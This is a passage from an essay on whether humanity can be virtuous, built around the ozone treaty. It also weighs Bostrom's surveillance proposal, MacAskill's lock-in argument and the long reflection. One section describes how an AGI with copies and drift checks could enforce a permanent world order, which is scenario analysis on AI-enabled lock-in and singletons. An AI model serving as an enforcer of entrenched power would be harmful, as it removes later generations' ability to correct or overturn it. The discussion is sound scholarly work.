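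This refutes the claim that the details never matter, but it does not show that humanity chooses, since the earthquake is also unpredictable and has no virtues. Sandberg also needs to show that *reasons* can spread from a few people to everyone, so that what humanity does depends partly on whether an argument is good. The ozone case supports this, because governments acted on the chemists' evidence and later tightened the treaty as the evidence improved.

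Someone could also make the reverse objection, that history is too chaotic for humanity to have any stable traits. Sandberg replies that people build institutions to make life more predictable, and that a large one, such as the medieval Catholic Church, can coordinate action across a whole civilisation.

### Which virtues could a civilisation have?

Sandberg suggests several, though he expects that people have yet to discover others.

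| Virtue | What it would mean for a civilisation |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Its picture of itself matches its real condition |
| Intellectual humility | It recognises that it may be wrong and avoids overconfidence |
| Creativity | It produces new and valuable ideas and explanations |
| Caution | It avoids extreme risks, above all existential ones |
| Courage | It manages risks in a well-judged way |
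| Patience | It resists short-term temptations for the sake of long-term benefits |
| Peacefulness | It settles its conflicts without violence |
| Environmental care | It turns people's concern for nature into institutions that protect it |
| Technological stewardship | It guides technology towards the general good and limits the harm |

He leaves out temperance because a civilisation feels no pleasure to be temperate about. Friendliness, modesty and wit could only be shown towards another civilisation, and we know of none. Part of courage is accepting that humanity will end one day and deciding which risks are worth reducing in the meantime.

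The reasons for a trait matter as well as its effects. Sandberg would not call a world without wars properly peaceful if it was totalitarian or if every country feared nuclear retaliation. The balance of terror that Hook defended would therefore not count as proper peace, even if it had lasted for ever. Patience can also be hard on individuals. A generation that leaves coal in the ground for its descendants may be worse off and will not see the benefit.

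Sandberg lists the control of CFCs as an example of technological stewardship. It also required patience, since the ozone layer over Antarctica is expected to recover 79 years after the treaty was signed, and most of the people who negotiated it will have died by then.

For an Aristotelian, virtues should help their owner flourish, so these virtues should help a civilisation flourish. Sandberg suggests that a civilisation might flourish when its inhabitants do, or when it is good at what civilisations do, such as holding together, reasoning about their affairs and acting on their surroundings. The first answer is safer, because a well-organised tyranny could hold together very well without its inhabitants flourishing.

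### Four accounts of group virtue

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to have a virtue. Sandberg compares their accounts but mentions the treaty only briefly and does not test it against them, so the verdicts that follow are this report's own.

On a summative account, a group has a virtue if most of its members have it. By this standard, humanity was not especially prudent about ozone. Most people in 1987 knew little about CFCs, and many of those who did know kept their refrigerators. We could count countries as the members instead, since all of them have ratified the treaty. But a country is also a group, so we would still have to explain what makes it prudent.

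Groups can also have traits that most of their members lack. A biologist may be too fond of his own theory to test it fairly, but if rivals are eager to prove him wrong and journals will publish their results, biology can be more open-minded than most biologists. This open-mindedness is non-summative because it depends on how the group works.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more formal reason why a group's view cannot always be the view of most members. Suppose three countries must decide whether to ban a chemical. All agree that they should ban it only if it destroys ozone *and* industry can replace it at a reasonable price.

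| | Does it destroy ozone? | Can industry replace it? | Should we ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Country B | Yes | No | No |
| Country C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group adopts the majority view on each question, it accepts both reasons for a ban but rejects the ban. To be consistent, it needs a procedure, such as voting on the two reasons and then doing whatever follows from the results. It would then ban the chemical, even though two of the three countries oppose a ban. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have views of its own and act on them. They explain this entirely by the individuals and how they are organised.

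The parties to the Montreal Protocol are organised in this way to some extent. Standing panels of scientists and engineers advise them on the damage chemicals do and on the available substitutes, and the governments then decide. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already under control, and the new limits also bind the governments that voted against them. In practice they have always reached consensus. So the parties do seem to be a group agent, a group that can form aims and act on them as a unit. But this agent consists of governments and deals with a limited class of chemicals.

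The philosopher Miranda Fricker adds a condition about motives. On her account, a group has a virtue when its members, *as* members, commit themselves to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. She draws on Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment, in which each person knows that the others are committed too. A delegate who privately thinks the ozone scare is exaggerated can still join such a commitment on behalf of her country.

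The treaty does well on this account. Its parties openly declared that they were determined to protect the ozone layer, and they have largely succeeded. But the treaty restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, so some governments may have joined to avoid those restrictions. If a government signed only so that its people could keep buying refrigerators, its reason for committing to protect the ozone layer was not that doing so was good.

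Fricker's account also fits a treaty better than it fits humanity. Ord's group agent includes "all of us over all time", but the dead could not commit to protecting the ozone layer and the unborn cannot do so yet. Sandberg thinks a group may not need an explicit agreement to become a collective subject. This helps to include living people who have never heard of the treaty, but it hardly helps to include the dead or the unborn.

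T. Ryan Byerly and Meghan Byerly propose that a group has a virtue to the extent that it is disposed to behave in the way characteristic of that virtue when the occasion arises. Virtue is then a matter of degree, and a group can keep it when its members change. Few of the officials who negotiated in Montreal still attend the meetings, but the group could be as prudent as before if their successors would respond to a new danger in the same way. To apply this account, we need to know what the parties do when something else goes wrong, and we cannot learn that from one treaty.

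Donald Beggs has a less demanding standard. He would credit a group with a virtue if it consistently behaves well, whatever its motives and even if none of its members has the virtue. The parties to the treaty easily meet this standard, since they have been phasing out harmful chemicals for almost forty years.

### Why a market is different

The treaty may pass Beggs's test too easily. If a chemist in 1975 had found a harmless substitute for CFCs that was also cheaper, every manufacturer would have switched to save money. The ozone layer would have been just as safe, without anyone thinking about it.

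Sandberg discusses markets for this reason. Traders who care only about their own profit can make a whole society prosperous, as Bernard Mandeville argued in *The Fable of the Bees*. Such a market is virtuous on Beggs's account. Sandberg thinks Fricker and the Byerlys would disagree, because nobody in the market is trying to make everyone prosperous and the market does not reflect on what it does.

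This is clearly right about Fricker, who requires the right motive, but less clearly right about the Byerlys. If virtue is only a disposition to behave in certain ways, a market that reliably replaces harmful products with better ones seems to have it. The Byerlys could answer that behaving prudently includes noticing a danger and responding to it, which the manufacturers in the example never did. But this answer brings reasons into an account that was meant to concern behaviour.

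The example counts against Beggs, at least for anyone who thinks virtue requires acting for the right reasons. It also shows why Sandberg was right to care how a civilisation comes to behave well. Manufacturers who switched to save money would have switched back if CFCs had become cheaper again, but governments that understood the danger would have had a reason to stop them.

### Virtue or self-interest?

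Protecting the ozone layer turned out to cost much less than it was worth. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty's benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancers, would be more than a hundred times its costs. By its figures, cutting CFCs would have been well worth it for the United States even if no other country had joined in. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had long resisted regulation but backed international limits in 1986. It had good reason to expect it could sell the substitutes.

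None of this shows that the governments lacked prudence. A man who gives up smoking because he wants to live is being prudent, even though he benefits. Many smokers would benefit from giving up but don't, so acting on one's long-term interest takes some self-command. DuPont's motives matter even less, because companies were not parties to the treaty. If the negotiators won over a powerful opponent by giving it something to gain, they were exercising practical wisdom.

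The timing is also evidence of prudence. Winner complained that regulators usually wait for proof of causation, but governments signed the treaty in 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole.

Self-interest is a more serious objection if we want to call humanity just or generous. The richer countries had produced most of the CFCs, so it was fair for them to pay for poorer countries to do without them. But China and India had stayed outside the treaty, and they could have undone much of its benefit by making CFCs for hundreds of millions of new refrigerators. They joined after the fund was agreed. The richer countries may have paid out of fairness or simply to protect themselves, and we can't tell which from the treaty itself.

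### One success and a lasting trait

A single good deed is weak evidence of a lasting trait, especially if it was easy. Suppose we think it equally likely that humanity is prudent or that it protects itself only when protection is cheap. If it is prudent, it might have had a 90% chance of agreeing on the ozone treaty. If it acts only when protection is cheap, the chance might still have been 80%, because this protection was cheap. The agreement should then raise our confidence in humanity's prudence from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If the danger had been expensive to avert, the two chances might have been 60% and 10%, and a success would have raised our confidence to 86%.

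Climate change is expensive to prevent, and humanity's record on it is poor. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide than it did in 1990. If patience were a settled trait of humanity, we would expect more of it here.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the same treaty. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but trap a lot of heat. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all the parties have met their first targets, and that global production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The parties therefore used an institution built for one problem to deal with another that it had partly caused. The Byerlys could reasonably count this as a sign of a disposition,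 though HFCs were also relatively cheap to replace.

Elsewhere the parties have been less careful. They exempted chemicals used as feedstocks (raw materials for other products) because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape and that factories would need less of them in future. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues found both assumptions wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to their figures as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). On these figures, emissions are roughly nineteen times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped.

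At current rates, this could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. The date implies that Reimann and colleagues measure recovery differently from the 2022 assessment, so the length of the delay is more useful than the date. An intellectually humble civilisation would have checked its assumptions sooner. Still, scientists found the mistake, and the parties can correct it.

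The record on truthfulness is similarly mixed. In 2018 scientists noticed that somebody was making a banned CFC again. Instruments in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. But the amount of another gas, HFC-23, in the atmosphere still does not match what countries report. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties encouraged one another to share measurements of it voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on arrangements for adding monitoring stations, which are scarce in the global South, or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

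These details are more useful than a general verdict on humanity's character, and they support the modest option that Ord left open. Someone who asks whether humanity is being truthful about HFC-23 will soon see that humanity needs more monitoring stations, whether or not it is really virtue-apt. On the bolder claim, the evidence supports only the view that the parties to the treaty can act as a group and have shown prudence about one family of chemicals, which is narrower than Sandberg's conclusion. Sandberg himself says that humanity's capacity to govern itself is still questionable.

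### Who caused the damage, and who repaired it?

People differed in how much they had damaged the ozone layer and how much danger they faced as a result. Saying that humanity damaged the layer and then repaired it misleadingly suggests one person cleaning up his own mess. Most of the CFCs came from richer countries, and a farmer in Rwanda who had never owned a refrigerator had done nothing that needed repair. Fair-skinned people in Australia and New Zealand were among those in most danger from the extra ultraviolet light.

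It is also hard to find an individual culprit for the early damage. Before 1974 nobody knew that CFCs harmed ozone, and no single can of hairspray made a measurable difference. The philosopher David Copp has argued that a collective can be morally responsible even when none of its members is. That does not seem to apply here, because humanity had no organisation through which it could have noticed the danger or decided to stop. People who could not have known or acted together were unlucky, and calling them collectively guilty adds nothing. After 1974, however, some governments and companies knew of the warning and resisted controls, so we can blame them specifically.

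We can also name many of the people who deserve credit, including Molina, Rowland and the scientists who measured the ozone over Antarctica. Some of the credit belongs to the group, since none of these people could have closed a factory in another country. But a group's achievement does not have to belong to everyone who benefits from it, just as a hospital's success does not belong to its patients.

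The difference affects how much each country should pay. At the 2026 meeting, again in Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund that helps poorer countries from 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from before. The fund had $965 million for the previous three years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat considers $695 million adequate. If it proves too small, calling humanity ungenerous would be wrong, because that would blame Rwanda as much as the countries that were supposed to pay.

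## Global surveillance and the long reflection: two plans for safety and the danger of lock-in

Thirteen years passed between the chemists' warning about CFCs and the ozone treaty, but humanity could withstand the delay because the gases did their damage slowly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers inventions that would allow much less time. He argues that civilisation might survive them only if states could watch everyone and some authority could overrule the states. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have instead proposed the long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs to decide what future it wants. Either plan could give a few people the power to determine the future permanently.

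### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. If the government had closed every physics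 department, some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason. The police could not have collected all the world's glass either. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but Bostrom expects that among billions there would be hundreds who did, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present state of the world, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. No reliable way exists to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to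 themselves.

"Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. But the low threshold weakens the case for permanent measures. Someone might accept a small risk of endless tyranny to avoid extinction, but refuse the same risk to avoid a disaster from which humanity could recover in a century.

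Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types.

| Type | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | A few individuals can cause mass destruction |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people each gain by doing a little damage |
| 0 | A collider that really does produce dangerous strangelets | Everyone overlooks a hidden danger |

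CFCs could have been a black ball of type 2b. They also trap heat, and Bostrom imagines a world in which industry needed far more of them and the warming came after a long delay.

### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom thinks the most obvious response, to stop inventing things, is hopeless as a general policy. He would also count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself, a judgement that Cremer and Kemp dispute. But he does want researchers to slow down the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

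He also doubts that making people kinder would help much against lone attackers. Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill between a million and ten billion people, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation then also ranges over four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers saves civilisation only if the original number would have been enough to devastate it and half that number would not. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance of this is roughly 0.3 / 4, or 7.5%. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number of attackers would reduce the risk by 5 or 10%.

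The remaining option is policing, for which Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer, send a drone or have the wearer arrested. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigation requires them. Bostrom calculates that watching everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

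Surveillance in one country could not stop someone elsewhere from releasing a disease that kills billions. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to make every state take part. In his scenario, a country that refused because it valued privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. Global governance is also his answer to type 2a, where the states themselves are the danger. Domestic surveillance might make that danger worse, since the bloodiest wars have been between states with firm control over their own people.

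Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system. A blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result within days of its publication, while a reliable system would take years to build. Governments might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it would be dangerous even if nobody intended to switch on the rest. To reduce the danger, designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used the system, and show each official only the information needed for a particular decision.

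### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, that is a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against doing so. He says little about those reasons because they are well known, and warns readers not to infer that they are weak.

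The drawbacks Bostrom does mention are serious. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to find people with unpopular beliefs. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might become guarded and conventional. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, people might never be able to show that another system worked better. Even a surveillance system that worked as intended could inspire other systems that lacked its safeguards. Bostrom would begin with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

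He is more open to the plan than these reservations suggest. He writes that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, and that a well-designed system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. Replying to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable and worried about relying too much on governance.

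### A calculation with a missing number

An invented example shows what a risk analyst could contribute. Suppose that without global surveillance, humanity has a 10% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of permanent despotism. With surveillance, the chances are 5% and 9%. Let extinction count as a loss of 1, and let *v* be the fraction of that loss that permanent despotism involves. The expected losses are then

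without surveillance: 0.10 + 0.02*v*

with surveillance: 0.05 + 0.09*v*

Surveillance is better when the second figure is smaller, which happens when 0.07*v* is less than 0.05, or when *v* is below about 0.71.

| Value of *v* | Expected loss without surveillance | Expected loss with surveillance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.068 | Surveillance |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.095 | Surveillance |
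| 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.131 | No surveillance |
| 1.2 | 0.124 | 0.158 | No surveillance |

An analyst who added up the chances of an existential catastrophe would reject surveillance, because it raises the total from 12% to 14%, while one who looked only at extinction would accept it, because it halves that risk. The first analyst would be implicitly setting *v* to 1, and the second would be setting it to 0.

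We have to choose *v* by judgement, because better data on cameras or viruses would not reveal it. The same judgement sets *t* in the model of Russell and Hook's quarrel, since *v* equals 1 − *t*. Someone who cares only about total happiness might give a low *v* to a despotism whose subjects were comfortable, while someone who thinks a life without self-government is hardly worth living would put *v* close to 1. If the despot tormented people, *v* could be above 1.

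Facts about despots should still affect the choice of *v*. In his essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that the people most likely to seize control of the world are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. If he is right, people should choose a higher *v* than they would for a randomly chosen dictator.

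The comparison also depends on the invented probabilities. If surveillance raised the risk of despotism to only 6%, the threshold for *v* would be 0.05 / 0.04, or 1.25, and surveillance would be better even if despotism were as bad as extinction. It is hard to see what evidence a government could use to determine whether the true figure was 6% or 9%.

The sum also leaves out what life would be like if neither catastrophe happened. With surveillance, there is an 86% chance of avoiding both, but everyone would still be wearing a camera. If that reduced the value of the future by 1%, the expected loss with surveillance would rise by 0.0086, and the threshold for *v* would fall from 0.71 to 0.59. If the reduction were 6%, surveillance would not be worth having even if despotism did no harm.

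### How temporary power could become permanent

The authority that Bostrom describes might be a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives examples including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed and enforced it.

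A good singleton could end arms races, but Bostrom warns that with a bad one, "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single country goes bad, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its neighbours can show that something better is possible. Under a bad singleton, there would be nowhere to emigrate to and no rivals or neighbours. Hook feared the same of world Communism. Sandberg adds that a singleton could be very good at reducing risk and still be "profoundly unvirtuous", because Bostrom's definition does not require it to deliberate wisely.

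Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. MacAskill gives examples in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which he quotes in the Forethought essay. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 people and helped wipe out Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth soon banned the Mass.

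New technology might remove the limits that defeated Mary. Much of MacAskill's case comes from "AGI and Lock-in", a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A world government that wanted to preserve a constitution for ever could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, then give the AGI control of the police and the army. The government would keep copies in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. From time to time it would reload the original system to check that newer ones had not drifted from their purpose. MacAskill compares this check to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

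Nobody can yet train an AI system to reliably keep one purpose, so the first step may be the hardest. But MacAskill describes other routes to lock-in. A ruler might live indefinitely, or fill every important post with digital copies of himself. A government might design its citizens, whether human or artificial, to approve of it, and it would then not need surveillance because nobody would want to rebel. Individuals might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party. If groups settled different stars and nobody could conquer a well-defended star, whoever reached each star first might control it indefinitely.

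A government would not need all this at the start, because it could use a short period of power to prepare for a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and gives the example of leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing power in each term. Its chance of surviving twenty terms is only 12%. But if it halves the risk each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of *never* losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. Surveillance introduced to stop terrorists would be an ideal first step for such a government.

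How likely lock-in is depends partly on how it is defined. Finnveden and colleagues consider something locked in once we become much less uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run. By this definition, China or the United States could lock in part of the future by becoming the dominant power, even if its government later changed completely. *What is lock-in* cites a narrower definition from Riedel, in which an AGI singleton has values that never change. The narrower kind is the greater threat to collective autonomy because later generations could do nothing about it.

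MacAskill expects that by the end of this century, the variance in how good the long-term future might be will have shrunk by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. That is a guess, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will happen. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls his own treatment of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". The expected loss from a tyranny depends heavily on whether it lasts a thousand years or a billion, but even a thousand years would deny dozens of generations any say in how they lived.

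### Would it be wrong to lock in good values?

Most people would want to prevent a permanent fascist empire. MacAskill points out that someone might therefore think it reckless *not* to lock in better values, since fascists could take over later if we leave the question open. But fascists could use the same argument against liberal democracy, so it can't show whose values to lock in.

One reason for caution about lock-in is that our values may be mistaken. MacAskill suggests that the American founders' liberal values might last for an extremely long time if the United States came to dominate a world run by AGI-enforced institutions. But the founders' constitution also protected slavery, and one clause barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. If an AGI had locked in everything the founders wrote, the result would have been disastrous. Americans could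 abolish slavery by amendment in 1865 because the founders had allowed later generations to change most of the constitution.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill generalises from cases like this. Plato and many later writers designed perfect societies that look dystopian to us, so we should expect our descendants to be appalled by the ones we design. That is a good reason for humility. But their disapproval would be evidence of our mistakes only if they had been free to think for themselves, since people designed by a dictator to love him would also be appalled by our values.

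Suppose, though, that we somehow knew our values were right. Locking them in would make a difference only if later generations would otherwise come to disagree with us, and then it would overrule them. People who think autonomy matters in itself will say that this wrongs those generations even if we are right, just as a father wrongs his grown-up daughter if he secretly controls whom she marries, however well he chooses.

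This objection is much weaker where the locked-in rule protects other people. A permanent ban on slavery would restrict later generations, but it would also protect those among them who would otherwise be enslaved and lose nearly all their autonomy. A permanent rule against abolishing elections or punishing dissent would keep people able to object, whereas a permanent state religion would take that ability away. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* draws a similar lesson from the American constitutional convention, which locked in a way of deliberating that left room for experiment.

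Even good rules of this kind need interpreting. People could disagree about whether an artificial mind can be a slave, or whether a new kind of vote counts as an election. If an AGI settled such questions for ever, it would lock in its own answers along with the rule. It would be safer to make the rule very hard to change but leave its interpretation to people who can correct one another.

### A pause to think

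Ord thinks humanity should make itself safe before it settles such questions. In his interview with Andy Fitch, he calls the first task "existential security", which means escaping present dangers and building lasting protection against new ones. The long reflection would follow, and might last for centuries. Participation would be voluntary and open to everyone. People would discuss how to govern other planets and how far to alter human bodies and minds. They would also have to decide whether to build one common future or let many different societies develop, perhaps under a constitution that kept them from fighting.

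MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of what he calls viatopia, a state in which society is on track for a nearly ideal future but hasn't yet decided what that future will be. He compares it to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career. A viatopia might include material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and debates in which better arguments tend to win, and it would keep many different futures possible. MacAskill thinks aiming for viatopia is better than pursuing a utopia. He also thinks it is better than solving problems one at a time, because people may soon face several enormous problems at once and will need some way to decide which comes first.

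Both philosophers want later people to have a real choice, which fits collective autonomy better than any fixed plan could. Sandberg objects that they expect humanity to become wise only after it is safe. He argues that virtue is needed earlier and is "not just a luxury for leisure civilizations". To become safe, governments would have to tell one another the truth about their weapons and keep agreements that gave them no quick reward. Governments that truthful and patient would already have much of the character that the long reflection was supposed to produce.

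Ord would partly agree. He told Fitch that humanity needs new institutions *now* to give it enough wisdom, prudence and patience to survive. But he also sees that if people become convinced they must never fail even once, the institutions that protect them may overreach, and humanity could lose much of its potential without noticing. This might happen in Bostrom's Panopticon.

Sandberg himself proposes that people build tools that help them build better tools, gradually improving their institutions and understanding. This is vague, but it has an advantage over both plans, because an institution that helps people catch lies about HFC-23 this year is useful even if nobody ever holds a long reflection.

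### Who would enforce the pause?

For the centuries of the long reflection, somebody would have to prevent any country or company from going ahead alone with a dangerous technology, or from settling the galaxy before the reflection was over. A voluntary agreement might hold for a while, but the longer the pause lasted, the more somebody could gain by breaking it. An enforcer strong enough to stop every cheat would be close to the authority Bostrom describes, and might need the same cameras. The long reflection would then depend on his plan having worked, and on the enforcer giving up power at the end.

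In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that a pause of centuries is hardly conceivable at present. He suggests starting with a month, because he thinks people who reflect a little may realise that they ought to reflect more. The country that leads in AI could halt its most advanced work for that long without losing its lead. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and later a few more. That country could also invite representatives of every nation to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with AGI. If they couldn't finish, they could adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate.

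He presents this as a benign version of lock-in escape velocity, but some of his readers worry about the resemblance. Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, pointed out that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, would be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year and so on. Watts also noted that a tyrant's motive for staying in power stays the same, whereas people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue. Another reader warned that people who want faster progress would oppose even a short pause if they expected it to be extended.

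Watts's first point is right, but it does not defeat the proposal, because a one-year constitution can lapse. Whether it does depends on who decides whether to renew it. If the leading country decides alone, it could extend the pause whenever a rival is about to catch up. A vote among all the countries at the convention would be harder to abuse, though the leading country might ignore it.

Humanity may not need a single enforcer. Sandberg thinks it could be autonomous without a singleton, just as a person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses. In the earlier *Serf's up*, Sandberg (2023) described law as a kind of singleton spread across a society. People follow common rules because they expect others to do the same, and this lets them solve problems none of them could solve alone. The ozone treaty shows that law can work between countries too. But the treaty can tolerate some smuggling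 of CFCs, whereas one cheat might destroy a world where nuclear bombs were easy to make. Spreading power out is therefore safer against dangers that build up slowly than against the sudden ones that worry Bostrom most.

### What if people never agree?

The long reflection might also end without an answer. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes a series of essays in which the best possible future is a narrow target that humanity would have to aim at deliberately and may well miss. Suppose, after 300 years of honest debate, half of humanity wants to fill the galaxy with as many happy beings as possible, and the other half wants a few small societies of free people. The two halves might understand each other perfectly and still disagree, because they started from different values.

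The order in which people do things may also affect where they end up. MacAskill worries about someone who uses future technology to give herself an unshakeable wish to obey a religious teacher and to keep that wish. She might go on reflecting for centuries, but her first choice would already have fixed the result. A rule against irreversibly altering one's own mind would help, though it would also restrict her autonomy, at least at first.

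Agreement also would not prove that people had found the truth. If everyone took advice from the same few AI systems, they might all make the same mistake. Bostrom says that a world in which everyone accepts the same values could be a singleton, and such a world could lose the critics who would have noticed what was wrong.

Ord's defenders can reply that humanity does not need to agree on everything. The two halves could each settle a different part of the galaxy and leave the other alone. This seems the best answer, though people would still first have to agree on a few common rules, such as a ban on torture and a right to leave. Children born in one part would not have chosen it, and a right to leave would be of little use to someone who lives light years from anywhere else.

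### Who decides, who can object and what can be undone

| | Surveillance and global governance | The long reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Those who control the cameras and the world authority | Everyone who joins the debate, but also whoever enforces the pause |
| Who can object? | Citizens, if officials tolerate dissent; no country may opt out | Anyone may argue; nobody may go ahead alone |
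| What can be undone? | The law, more easily than the system itself | Almost everything during the pause, perhaps very little afterwards |

On the first two points, the long reflection is better in principle. Its purpose is to let people disagree, whereas a surveillance system has to treat some unusual behaviour as a threat. Bostrom predicts that once easily made nuclear bombs had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Such a policy might even reduce expected loss, since a bomb can kill far more than a hundred people. It would still be a grave injustice to the innocent people in prison, who would be badly placed to object.

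But the long reflection is little help against a black ball that arrives next week. If a blogger had just explained how to make a plague in a kitchen, even people who hate surveillance would want the police to find the first person to try it. A just government could act at once and still be honest about what it was doing, tell people when the emergency would end, and compensate anyone it had wrongly locked up. A brave public might also accept some danger to keep its freedom, though how much depends on whether the danger is the destruction of a city or human extinction.

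The long reflection could also end in lock-in. People can change their minds while it lasts, but once their descendants have set off for millions of stars, nobody may be able to call them back. A bad decision at that point could be as permanent as a dictator's.

Surveillance is hard to undo from the moment it is installed. Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, imagines cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would remain available to anyone who later came to power through panic or malice. A month's pause, by contrast, ends unless someone extends it. Legislators could likewise make every emergency surveillance law expire unless an independent body voted to renew it, though they would also have to pay for removing the cameras.

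## A comfortable future run by machines: what humanity loses if it no longer decides

A world government with cameras in every home would take humanity's choices away by force, but people might also give them up willingly, one at a time, because machines chose better. Suppose that by 2200 there is no war or poverty, and machines set the budgets, write the laws and decide which planets to settle. They do all this well, and hardly anyone complains. Judged by expected deaths, this future would look like a great success, so if humanity has lost anything, expected deaths don't measure it.

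### The Culture and its Minds

The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society much like this, called the Culture. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among his declared readers, so some of the people who run AI companies know the example well.

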